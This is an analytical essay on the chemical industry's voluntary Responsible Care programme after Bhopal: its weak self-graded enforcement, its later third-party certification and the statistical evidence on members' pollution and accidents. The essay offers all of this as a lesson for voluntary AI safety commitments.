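# Responsible Care after Bhopal as a test of voluntary AI safety commitments

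## How Responsible Care began and how it was enforced

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's voluntary programme for health, safety and the environment. Canadian chemical companies launched it in 1985, and American companies followed at the end of the decade. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop's *Responsible Care* (2004) counts versions of it in 45 countries by 2000. The programme comes up in arguments about AI because the companies that build the most capable AI models also make voluntary safety promises, and the chemical industry's promises are old enough for researchers to have compared firms that made them with firms that did not. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, for instance, examines the programme's history for lessons for AI standards.

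### Bhopal and a shared reputation

Late on 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. Methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, is poisonous to breathe and reacts violently with water. About 43 tons of it vaporised and drifted over the city through the night. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that held 50.9% of the subsidiary's shares.

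Estimates of the Bhopal death toll vary widely. Eckerman and Børsen (2018), in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, give a range of 3,000 to 10,000 for the first weeks and think at least 8,000 people probably died within days. The official figure in 1991 was 3,928. Von Knebel gives a range of 3,000 to 16,000. A reliable count is probably impossible because the police dumped unregistered bodies in a river and hospital assistants had orders to stop counting.

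Eckerman and Børsen recount that Union Carbide had identified 61 hazards at the Bhopal plant, 30 of them major, in a confidential audit in May 1982, but concluded that nothing needed immediate correction. On the night of the leak, the gas scrubber and the cooling system were out of use and the tank's temperature alarm did not work. Responsible Care, the programme that grew out of the disaster, also relied for years on companies inspecting themselves.

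After a leak in 1985 at another Union Carbide pesticide plant, this one in Institute, West Virginia, American firms could hardly treat Bhopal as a foreign problem.

Most chemical companies had nothing to do with either plant, but both damaged their reputations. In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured how opinion of the company changed with distance from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow in particular, while those farther away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry, Moffet and colleagues report. American polls showed the same pattern, and between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian association, complained that if a paint company did something wrong,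 "we will all be tarred by the same brush".

The public judges every firm in an industry by the worst of them, so a firm gains little from being careful, and its competitors bear much of the damage if it is careless. King and Lenox call this shared reputation a "reputational" commons, comparing it to a fishery that any one boat can help to ruin. They note that overfishing hurts fishermen directly, whereas pollution hurts a chemical firm mainly by changing what people think of it. A trade association can therefore serve its members by improving public perception without reducing pollution.

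LaPlante (1998), in *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*, a report for the campaign group U.S. PIRG, described Responsible Care as a campaign to reverse a bad public image. The industry did not really deny this motive; its stated purpose was to improve performance and thereby improve perception. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, thought there was some evidence that the large companies did intend to improve performance, because they had concluded that advertising would not be enough. The industry also wanted to get ahead of the law. Bélanger warned that public mistrust could bring restrictions the industry would find unmanageable.

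### Adoption in Canada and the United States

In Canada, the principles came before the Bhopal disaster. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a non-binding, one-page policy statement in 1979, and a dozen members signed it in 1983. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as the standard of reasonable care after an accident. In February 1984, twelve industry leaders reporting on a study for the federal government published guiding principles that later became the basis of the programme, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. After Bhopal, the association made the commitment a condition of membership. Moffet and colleagues date that step to 1984, while the association dates the launch to 1985. The later date fits better with a disaster that happened in December 1984.

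For the United States, sources name 1988, 1989 and 1990, and mostly they mean different events:

- **1988.** The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main US trade association, adopted the programme on 31 October as an obligation of membership, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest.
- **1989.** The CMA's members ratified it in October, according to King and Lenox. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, also places the board's vote to make it compulsory in this year, which conflicts with Quality Digest.
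- **1990.** The CMA opened its public campaign, timed to the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day. Von Knebel notes that it had test-marketed every aspect of the programme first.

Most likely, the association committed to Responsible Care in 1988 and its members ratified it a year later. The most important year for studies of the programme's effects is 1990, because King and Lenox count firms as participants from then.

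### What membership required

The CMA, later renamed the American Chemistry Council (ACC), had about 180 member firms when King and Lenox wrote, and these made most of the industry's output. Each firm had to adopt Responsible Care or leave the association. Adoption meant accepting ten guiding principles and implementing six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, distribution, employee health and safety, and "product stewardship", meaning responsibility for a chemical after it has left the plant.

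These were standards for inputs. Members had to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists, but they chose their own targets and how to reach them. At first they also chose their own timetable. The CMA told them to move "at the pace that's right for them" and set no deadline until 1996, when its board gave them until the end of 1999.

Once a year each firm graded its own progress and sent the result to the CMA over its chief executive's signature. Von Knebel sets out the scale:

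| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing done yet |
| 2 | Taking stock of what the firm already does |
| 3 | Drawing up plans |
| 4 | Carrying the plans out |
| 5 | The practice is in place |
| 6 | The firm is reviewing the practice again |

None of the six grades referred to emissions, injuries or accidents, so a firm could reach the top of the scale in a year when its pollution rose. According to Nash, only a consultant knew how each firm had scored, and the consultant tabulated results for the membership as a whole. In 1992 Union Carbide's chief executive, Robert Kennedy, conceded that critics of the self-reporting "have a point", and added that companies used different formats, time frames and definitions.

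The CMA's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently operated in a manner inconsistent with Responsible Care, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". From 1996, staff gave a board committee the names of firms that lagged behind, and board members and staff then urged those firms to do more. Nash adds that some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure, though the association still said it had expelled nobody.

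Several factors may explain the reluctance. American antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. Trade associations also depend on their members' dues. Officials of the Canadian programme acknowledged that shared reputation makes expulsion unattractive too, because an expelled firm can still have an accident that damages the whole industry's reputation, and the remaining members have lost their leverage over it.

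The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and resell chemicals, did expel firms under a code modelled on Responsible Care. According to Nash, it terminated three memberships in 1995 over a review of written policies and later nine more for refusing on-site audits. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict, because their suppliers, the large chemical manufacturers, were already auditing them individually and could take their business elsewhere.

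### How little could satisfy a code

The pollution prevention code, set out in the Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care®*, shows what the standards required. It lists fourteen practices. Senior management must commit to ongoing reductions. Each facility must inventory its wastes and releases, evaluate their potential impact on health and the environment, set priorities and goals, and update the inventory at least annually. It must discuss the results with employees and the public. The central practice, number six, is the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", preferably at source, then by recycling, then by treatment.

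None of the fourteen practices specifies how large a reduction must be. According to the preamble, quantitative goals "will be established" and firms should strive for annual reductions, although new operations or higher production may increase releases. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet the reduction requirement by redesigning a production process, phasing out a solvent, or using less paper in its offices.

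Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of a toxic solvent every year. Its owner writes a policy, completes the inventory, holds a meeting for the neighbours and adopts a goal of cutting office waste by a tenth. Office waste falls, but the plant still releases 100 tonnes of solvent a year. On King and Lenox's reading, the cut in office waste counts as an ongoing reduction, so the owner can enter a five for the practice on the form. The plant must also send the CMA its figures for toxic releases, but it already had to file these for the Toxics Release Inventory, the US government's public record of such releases since 1987.

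Many firms did more than this minimum. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized companies in 1995. The companies ranged from "drifters", who did little beyond documenting what they already did, to "leaders", who put significant resources into the programme and spoke of a whole new way of thinking. All 16 had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals. So the codes could change behaviour where managers wanted them to, but they gave the CMA very little power over managers who did not.

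### Canada's outside verification

The Canadian association used a similar structure with stricter checks. Its six codes contained 152 elements, and a new member had three years to implement them all. A National Advisory Panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed drafts of the codes, and a typical code went through six or seven versions before the panel and the board were satisfied. The CMA also had a public panel, but a former member recalls in the essay *Environmental Ethics* that the association picked the panel's members and agenda, and that the panel had no research budget of its own.

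In 1994 the Canadian association reported that firms with at least three years' membership had implemented 98% of the code elements. The figure came entirely from the firms' own reports, and critics, including some on the advisory panel, wanted an independent check, which the association introduced that year. A team of industry experts, a representative of the advisory panel and a local resident visited each company, read its documents and interviewed managers, suppliers, customers and neighbours. The association later required repeat visits every three years.

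Moffet and colleagues regard this system as among the most advanced in any country's programme, but still only a partial answer. The teams assessed whether a company had a sound management system rather than measuring its emissions, and they were not licensed as financial auditors are. Membership did not guarantee legal compliance either. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental legislation. The association did ask one company to leave because it had neglected the public outreach requirements.

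### Two predictions about a scheme without sanctions

King and Lenox chose Responsible Care because two bodies of theory disagree about what such a programme will do.

Many economists would expect a program like Responsible Care to fail because of adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that poor performers join because membership hides their record. Outsiders see every member display the same logo and principles, so a dirty firm gains more from joining than a clean one does. Moral hazard means that members make less effort than they otherwise would because nobody can check or punish them. Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a firm can cite the codes as evidence that it followed accepted practice. But in the United States, Responsible Care was attached to an association that many firms already belonged to, so in the early years adverse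 selection had to work mainly through which firms stayed and which joined later.

Other scholars think informal pressure can take the place of penalties. A chief executive who has to admit to a group of peers that the company is behind will want to avoid doing so again. Managers who work with a code for years may come to accept its values, such as the idea that a firm is responsible for its product even after it leaves the factory. Members can also teach one another methods that cut pollution and save money. Canada's experience offers some support for this view. Its chief executives met every quarter in regional groups to compare progress, and large companies helped small ones install emission controls, despite some unease about helping competitors.

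Gunningham also distinguishes two problems that need different remedies. If firms are free riders, who will benefit from a better industry reputation without contributing to it whenever they can, the scheme needs penalties. But perhaps most firms would do their share if they were confident that the others were doing theirs. He calls this the "assurance" problem, and its remedy is trustworthy information about what other members are doing. The early American programme provided neither penalties nor such information. Its only progress reports were self-graded, and members could not see each other's.

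The two camps make opposite, testable predictions. If peer pressure, norms and know-how are enough, members should improve faster than comparable non-members, and the worst members should feel the most pressure. If opportunism outweighs these forces, members should improve more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found that members cut their toxic releases no faster than non-members, but this result needs careful interpretation.

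### From peer review to compulsory certification

The CMA began to tighten the programme before that study appeared. Its first step was an optional peer review called management systems verification, which Nash dates to 1994 and von Knebel to 1996. A consultant hired by the CMA assembled a team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the community. The team questioned panels of staff and walked around the plant. It checked whether the firm had, for example, a documented plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. The firm owned the report and decided who could read it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000, and participation eventually passed 60%.

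Some customers were unimpressed by Responsible Care. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association argued that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but Ford still insisted on an independent audit. Critics quoted in Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO* called the peer review informal and lacking in independence. The association responded with a combined specification, RC14001, which allowed one outside audit to certify a firm to both Responsible Care and ISO 14001.

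Meanwhile, the share of the programme's content that laws and regulations required rose from about 13% in its early years to about 75% by 2000, according to figures that von Knebel quotes. A member that fully followed the codes in 1990 was doing much that no regulator required. Ten years later it was mostly obeying the law, and the association could no longer present the programme as leadership beyond compliance.

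In 2002 the board replaced the old codes of practice with a single management system and added a compulsory security programme in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, said it was seriously considering Lenox's research and other criticism. Third-party certification, in which an outside body audits a firm to confirm that it follows the programme, then became compulsory. According to von Knebel, the association decided in 2003 that every member had to obtain certification within two years and warned that failure would be grounds for removal. The first audits took place in 2004, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) treat certification as in force from 2005.

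Auditors examined a company's headquarters systems and a sample of its sites. A company with more than 40 sites had to have at least eight of them audited. Companies could also choose their own auditor, which von Knebel counts as a further limit on how much outsiders would trust the result.

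## Whether members cut pollution faster than non-members

American chemical firms cut their toxic releases during the 1990s whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. *Protecting the Environment*, published by the trade association, the American Chemistry Council, reports that members' hazardous air pollutants fell 6% between 2017 and 2023. This figure cannot show that the programme works, because non-members may have cut their pollution just as much. Testing this requires the same measurements from members and non-members, which exist for the US chemical industry from 1987 onwards.

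### The data and the measure

The measurements come from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which Congress created in 1986 in response to Bhopal and the West Virginia leak, according to *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). More than 19,000 factories filed reports for the first year, according to EPA (2015). The best evidence about this voluntary programme exists only because a law required both members and non-members to report.

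The reported release figures are rough. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* notes that plants may calculate or estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Large drops in reported air emissions also have not always matched readings from EPA's monitors. These inaccuracies matter for comparing members with non-members mainly if one group reports more carefully than the other.

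King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned roughly a third of the facilities. The smallest plants are missing because a facility had to report only if it had at least ten employees and handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical.

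King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because the list runs from phosgene, a chemical weapon, to food colouring, and simply adding up pounds would be misleading. They based the weights on how large an accidental spill must be before emergency reporting rules apply. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

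Size and product matter too. A large plant usually releases more than a small one, and a maker of synthetic fibres releases more than a maker of industrial gases. For every sub-industry in every year, King and Lenox fitted a curve relating weighted releases to the number of employees. They then scored each facility:

*relative emissions = actual weighted releases − releases predicted from the facility's size, sub-industry and year*

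A positive score means that a plant is dirtier than its peers. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more, and its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next. Because scores are relative to the industry, a firm that cuts its releases at the same pace as its peers shows no improvement.

### Which firms were members

In 1990, members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other chemical firms. King and Lenox measured how well known firms were by asking business students which company names and brands they recognised. Members also worked in dirtier sub-industries, and within those sub-industries they polluted more than expected for their size.

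King and Lenox take this as support for the adverse selection theory. But many of these firms were already in the association when Responsible Care began, so the firms that joined or left later are a better test. Those that did so between 1991 and 1996 looked much like the existing members, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

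Members may also have looked dirtier than they were. If they reported their releases more fully than other firms did, they would seem to pollute more by comparison. King and Lenox also measured size by number of employees, so a plant that made a lot of product with few workers would seem to pollute heavily for its size.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes a comparison of four trade association programmes covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox speculates that the expulsions explain the difference, but four programmes are too few to settle this.

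### Improvement after 1990

In the raw data, membership had almost no correlation (−0.004) with a firm's yearly improvement. Members improved more slowly than non-members only after adjusting for firms' starting emissions. Firms with high relative emissions in one year generally improved more in the next, partly because accidents and start-up problems pass and perhaps because such firms still had cheap improvements to make. Members started with higher relative emissions, so they should have improved faster than average, but they did not.

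King and Lenox adjusted for starting emissions, sub-industry, size, focus on chemicals and visibility. At the level of firms, the coefficient on membership is −0.045, with a standard error of 0.014, meaning that a member's score improved by 0.045 less each year than a similar non-member's. An estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, and this one is more than three times its standard error. But the gap is modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly improvement across firms. For individual facilities, the coefficient is −0.021, with a standard error of 0.008.

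This adjustment works only for recorded differences. Members might have differed in unrecorded ways, such as having older equipment or making products that were harder to clean up than others in the same sub-industry. King and Lenox therefore ran a second version with fixed effects, a method that compares each firm only with itself in other years. Anything about a firm that stays constant, such as a product that is hard to clean up, doesn't affect that comparison.

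A limitation of this method is that its estimate depends on the minority of firms that joined late or left early. A firm that was a member without a break from 1990 to 1996 provides no information about the effect of membership, because its status never changed.

With fixed effects, the firm-level coefficient is −0.070 (standard error 0.040). Members' estimated disadvantage is larger than without fixed effects, but much less precise, with a plausible range from about −0.15 to just above zero. The facility-level coefficient is −0.009 (standard error 0.021), which is indistinguishable from zero.

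King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that Responsible Care made its members worse. They are more confident that it did not make them better, because the estimates all point the same way. That reading seems fair. In their summary, they call the slower improvement "weakly supported", and Lenox later wrote of "weak evidence" for it. The Duke Chronicle went further in 2002, reporting that members had improved at a "significantly slower" rate.

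Membership and the other factors together account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in improvement. Much of the rest probably arises because plants cut pollution in occasional large steps. When a factory installs a scrubber or a new process, its releases drop sharply that year but barely change for several years before and after.

### How much the pace changed

King and Lenox also compared the years before Responsible Care, 1987 to 1989, with 1990 to 1996. To detect whether the whole industry began cutting pollution faster, they used the percentage fall in each firm's total weighted releases. They divided each fall by the average of the two years' releases, so a drop from 100 to 90 counts as 0.105.

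In King and Lenox's basic firm-level model, non-members' yearly improvement was 0.108, or about 11 percentage points, higher after 1990 than before. The model adds a term of −0.091 for members, so their yearly improvement rose by 0.017, or less than two percentage points. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than they had before the programme.

Their facility-level results do not support that conclusion so well. The same subtraction for all four models gives these changes in yearly improvement after 1990:

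| Model | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 0.108 | 0.017 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | 0.119 | 0.011 |
| Facilities | 0.131 | 0.057 |
| Facilities, with fixed effects | 0.193 | 0.107 |

In the facility models, members' plants sped up their pollution cuts by roughly half as much as other plants. Large members may have done better than small ones, which could explain the difference from the firm-level models, because a firm with thirty plants counts thirty times in the facility models and only once in the firm-level ones. All four models show members speeding up less than non-members, but only the firm-level models support the claim that members hardly sped up at all. The baseline is also uncertain, because the earlier period contains at most three yearly changes, from the first years in which plants had to file these reports.

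None of this means that members were polluting more each year. The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period.

### Correcting for the kind of firm that joins

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper that preceded Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's published 2013 study, says it is difficult to draw conclusions from King and Lenox's results, mainly because of selection bias: firms that joined may have already differed from those that did not. This bias could go in either direction. If firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, they will improve slowly even if the programme is useful, and a simple comparison with non-members will make it look useless. But the same comparison will credit the programme with cuts it did not cause if firms join when they are about to cut pollution anyway.

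Fixed effects should help with this, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think King and Lenox had too few plants that changed status to get a precise estimate. They also distrust the data on output. King and Lenox had employee counts for 1996 and worked backwards to earlier years, partly by using the production ratio that plants enter on their TRI forms. A plant whose output has fallen by 20% should enter 0.8, but it might enter 8 or 80. Such errors tend to pull an estimate towards zero, so the lack of a significant result could reflect bad data.

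Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own remedy is an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a firm joins but has no direct effect on the outcome. In their hypothetical example, local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes membership cheaper or more attractive for Dow. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant is covered too, because firms join as a whole. But New Jersey politics give Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. So if plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier when their owners have reasons elsewhere to join, membership should be the cause.

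This works only for firms with several plants, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, mainly whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began and how common membership was among other plants in the sub-industry.

The 2013 version of the study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Toxicity-weighted pollution was an estimated 15.9% higher at members' plants than at statistically equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase from membership offset roughly four years of reductions.

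The working paper, which covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms, was less damning. It measured pollution intensity, meaning toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The estimated average effect of membership was an increase of 3% to 5%, which was not statistically significant; the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Rises of 7% to 9% appeared only in some specifications that estimated the effect separately for different periods, and they were significant only at the lenient 10% level. The estimated effect depends heavily on the choice of sample and method, since it differs this much between versions of one study. Neither version found that the programme made members' plants cleaner on average.

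### How the correction reverses the raw figures

A footnote in the working paper, however, seems to show that members improved faster. Between 1990 and 2000, their average pollution intensity fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% among non-members.

Two features of the data help to explain them. Members' plants were on average about three times as pollution-intensive as non-members' plants, so they had more to cut. A small number of extremely dirty plants also dominate the averages, so when a few of them clean up, the group's average falls sharply even if most members' plants have hardly changed.

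The regressions compare plants that had similar pollution the year before, and most also adjust for size, sub-industry and neighbourhood. These controls reverse the comparison, making members' pollution intensity roughly 12% to 24% higher than non-members' before any correction for selection. Using instruments to correct for selection shrinks the gap to the 3% to 5% already mentioned. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger infer that firms with more difficulty in reducing pollution were more likely to join, and that some of the gap in the ordinary regressions reflected that difficulty rather than the programme.

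The reliability of the corrected figure depends on the instruments. The Dow example assumes that a clean-up in New Jersey does not make one in Louisiana much cheaper. But chemical companies do move methods between their own plants, and if Dow did so, the calculation would attribute to Responsible Care a cut it had not caused. Dow might also pay for the work in New Jersey by postponing work in Louisiana, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

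Earlier membership of the association is a more doubtful instrument. In the working paper, firms that had belonged to the association before Responsible Care owned 89% of members' plants, against 5% of non-members' plants. This overlap makes it hard to separate the programme's effect from the effect of long-standing differences between the association's firms and others. The instruments passed the standard statistical tests, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument is valid.

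In the working paper, membership had a more favourable effect at plants that had polluted heavily the year before, which gives slight support to the idea that peer pressure and shared know-how help the worst performers. But counting each plant once for every year, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that the programme significantly reduced pollution intensity among members in only 77 cases and significantly raised it in 2,459.

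### Effects that these comparisons miss

Comparing members with non-members would understate Responsible Care's effect if the programme also made non-members cleaner. The codes instructed members to check the environmental performance of suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary, and many of those businesses were presumably outside the association. King and Lenox suggest another possibility, that the programme turned public attention towards firms that had not joined. Either could have contributed to non-members' faster improvement after 1990.

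But the public could by then look up any plant's releases in the Toxics Release Inventory, and federal rules on hazardous air pollutants applied to both members and non-members. These pressures could have produced the same acceleration without Responsible Care. Separating their effects from the programme's would require a group of similar firms that the programme could not have influenced, and the American chemical industry had none. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubt that the lack of such a group changes much, since members shared methods directly and should have gained more from them than outsiders did.

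The TRI also covers only part of what members promised. It records how much of a chemical a plant releases, which is relevant to the pollution prevention code, but a plant could improve its emergency plans, transport safety or worker protection without changing its yearly releases. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because accidents are too rare to be informative about a single firm. But Responsible Care began in response to an accident, and plant managers may have put more effort into preventing another one than into reducing routine emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger examined this possibility in a separate study.

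## What happened to accidents, and what outside audits changed

The best evidence in favour of Responsible Care concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimate that the programme prevented 2.99 serious accidents a year for every 100 plants its members owned, a cut of about 69%. The same researchers found no such benefit for pollution. Nobody had tested whether this or any similar programme reduced industrial accidents until their accident study appeared in 2013, but the national commission on the 2010 BP oil spill had already recommended Responsible Care as a model for oil and gas drilling.

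### Serious accidents from 1988 to 2001

The data cover 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 firms. An accident counts if it killed at least one worker or hospitalized at least three, because employers had to report such accidents to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. The plants had 304 such accidents in 14 years.

In the raw figures, members' plants had a serious accident in 1.59% of plant-years (one plant observed for one year), compared with 1.12% at other plants. This is weak evidence against the programme, since members tended to own larger plants, with more workers who could get hurt. But it means the estimated benefit depends entirely on the accident rate members would have had without Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that rate at 4.31%, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants.

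| Accidents, as % of plant-years | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members without the programme, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 |
| Accidents related to the codes or to process safety | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 |

At 4.31%, members' plants would have had about 340 serious accidents over the period, but members' and non-members' plants in the data had 304 in total.

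The middle row of the table is even stranger. It covers accidents in which investigators cited a violation related to the programme's codes, along with leaks, fires, explosions and accidents involving high pressure. These are a subset of all serious accidents, so they cannot be more frequent than the total, yet the estimate for them is 6.70%. This is possible because Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each category separately, without requiring the results to be consistent. Since the estimate for this category is so far off, the estimates for the others are probably not very reliable either.

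The high figures come from how the model handles selection bias. It estimates two equations together, one for whether a plant's owner is a member and one for whether the plant has an accident. Some plants belong to members even though their recorded characteristics make membership unlikely. If these plants also have more accidents than their characteristics predict, the model implies that accident-prone firms joined. The programme's estimated effect is then the difference between the higher accident rate the model predicts for those firms without the programme and the rate in the data.

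The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard under which a programme with no effect would appear to have one about one time in ten. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents alone is not significant even at that level.

Matching gives a much smaller estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction equal to roughly 30% of members' actual accident rate. It compares members' plants with non-members' plants that looked about equally likely to be in the programme. Matching corrects only for recorded differences, so it would understate the benefit if accident-prone firms were more likely to join and overstate it if careful firms were.

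The estimated savings range from $180 million to $800 million a year, depending mostly on which of the two methods is used. Both estimates assume that an accident causes $26 million of property damage, a figure from studies of accidents at chemical and petrochemical plants. But some accidents in the OSHA data are falls or amputations, which damage very little property, so even the lower estimate may be too high.

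### The weak point of the larger estimate

The larger estimate depends on an instrumental variable, which must not affect accidents directly. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules already required plants to control. A firm with a high share already had to cut these emissions, so it could join the programme for the good publicity and follow its pollution code at little extra cost.

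They give several reasons why this share should not affect accidents directly. Plants control hazardous air pollutants by burning or absorbing them before the air leaves the site, but prevent accidents by putting guards on machines and watching for dangerous pressure or heat. Separate agencies regulate the two, with little coordination. Long-term exposure to toxic chemicals can make workers ill, but usually too slowly to appear in the accident records.

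These arguments cover what a plant does about its pollution, but not what it makes. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, acknowledge that the share reflects differences in production technology, and some technologies are more dangerous than others. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran adjust for industry and each plant's pollution, which should remove some of this problem. The adjustment would not account for a difference between two plants in the same industry that release similar amounts but run at different pressures.

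Researchers also disagree about whether the instrument makes firms more or less likely to join. Li and colleagues expected a high share to discourage firms from joining, because a firm already paying for compulsory equipment will not want further costs. That is at least as plausible as the opposite argument. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, firms with a high share were more likely to be members. *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017) applied much the same model to later years and found that such firms were, if anything, less likely to be members.

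The later data did not reproduce the fall in accidents either. For 1995 to 2010, the estimated effect of membership was a reduction, but it was not statistically significant. For 1995 to 2004 it was an increase, also not significant. Only 2005 to 2010 shows a reduction significant at the 10% level. In those years, however, the share of hazardous air pollutants hardly predicted membership, so it was not a usable instrument.

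Li and colleagues suggest that the programme reduced accidents only in its early years, or that non-members later caught up. Either is possible, but the original estimate may also have been too high. Responsible Care may well have prevented some serious accidents in its first decade, but the evidence that it cut them by two-thirds is weak.

### Why a programme might improve safety but not pollution

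If accidents did fall, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation for the contrast with pollution is that the two improvements differ in what they cost a firm and what the firm gains from them.

Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs. Much of the improvement can come from managers paying attention, and workers have reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting toxic releases, however, often means redesigning a process or installing treatment equipment, which takes capital. Several chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory were unregulated, so a firm might earn nothing by releasing less of them.

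The explanation works only if managers overlook precautions that would save money, because otherwise firms would take those precautions without a voluntary programme. Managers do sometimes overlook them, as Union Carbide's neglect of its own audit at Bhopal shows. Responsible Care gave chief executives some reasons to look for such precautions, through signed annual reports, peer pressure and compulsory safety self-audits.

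This account fits both results, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran did not test it directly. They had no measure of managers' attention or the cost of each improvement. The distinction between the two kinds of improvement is also not so clear, since replacing an old reactor or adding a backup cooling system takes capital too. If the explanation is right, a voluntary programme works best by reminding firms of their own interests, and does much less when the benefits go mainly to other people.

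### The association's own safety figures

The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024), a press release based on data from more than 150 members, states that members have a better worker safety rate than US manufacturing as a whole. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, a trade article on the 2023 results, attributes lower injury and illness rates to taking part in the program.

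Comparing members with all manufacturing omits the most relevant comparison, which is with chemical companies outside the association. Manufacturing includes foundries, sawmills and meatpacking plants, where people work close to blades and heavy machinery. A chemical plant could easily have fewer injuries than these without any voluntary programme. Members may also have already had lower injury rates before they joined, and a fall over the past five years could be due to new equipment, stricter law or changes in membership.

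Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. Cuts, strains and falls are far more common than explosions, so a company can improve its injury rate while a storage tank's alarm stays broken. The association's claim is therefore compatible with the accident data showing that members' plants had more serious accidents than other chemical plants.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care* cited chemical discharges reported to the federal contact point for spills from 1990 to 2003 as evidence that the industry had failed to protect the public. But without a comparison with non-members, neither a large number of spills nor a low injury rate can show whether Responsible Care worked.

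### Before and after compulsory audits

Members had to obtain third-party certification from 2005, which gave researchers a better test than they had for the original programme. They could subtract the change at non-members' plants after 2005 from the change at members' plants. This would cancel out any lasting difference between the groups, as well as the effects of a regulation or recession that affected both equally.

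In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna examined how third-party certification affected emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. A 2013 draft of their study had found that certification reduced members' emissions. Li and colleagues relied on that draft when they argued in 2014 that audits could help where a voluntary programme was otherwise failing. The published study no longer supports that argument.

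Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied accidents at 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms, also from 1996 to 2010. Certification had no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were.

The 2014 version of the accident study used a larger sample but still contained only 150 serious accidents in 16 years, 55 of them at members' plants. Members averaged 3.2 a year in the ten years before certification and 3.8 in the six years after. Non-members averaged 5.9 and 6.0 over the same periods.

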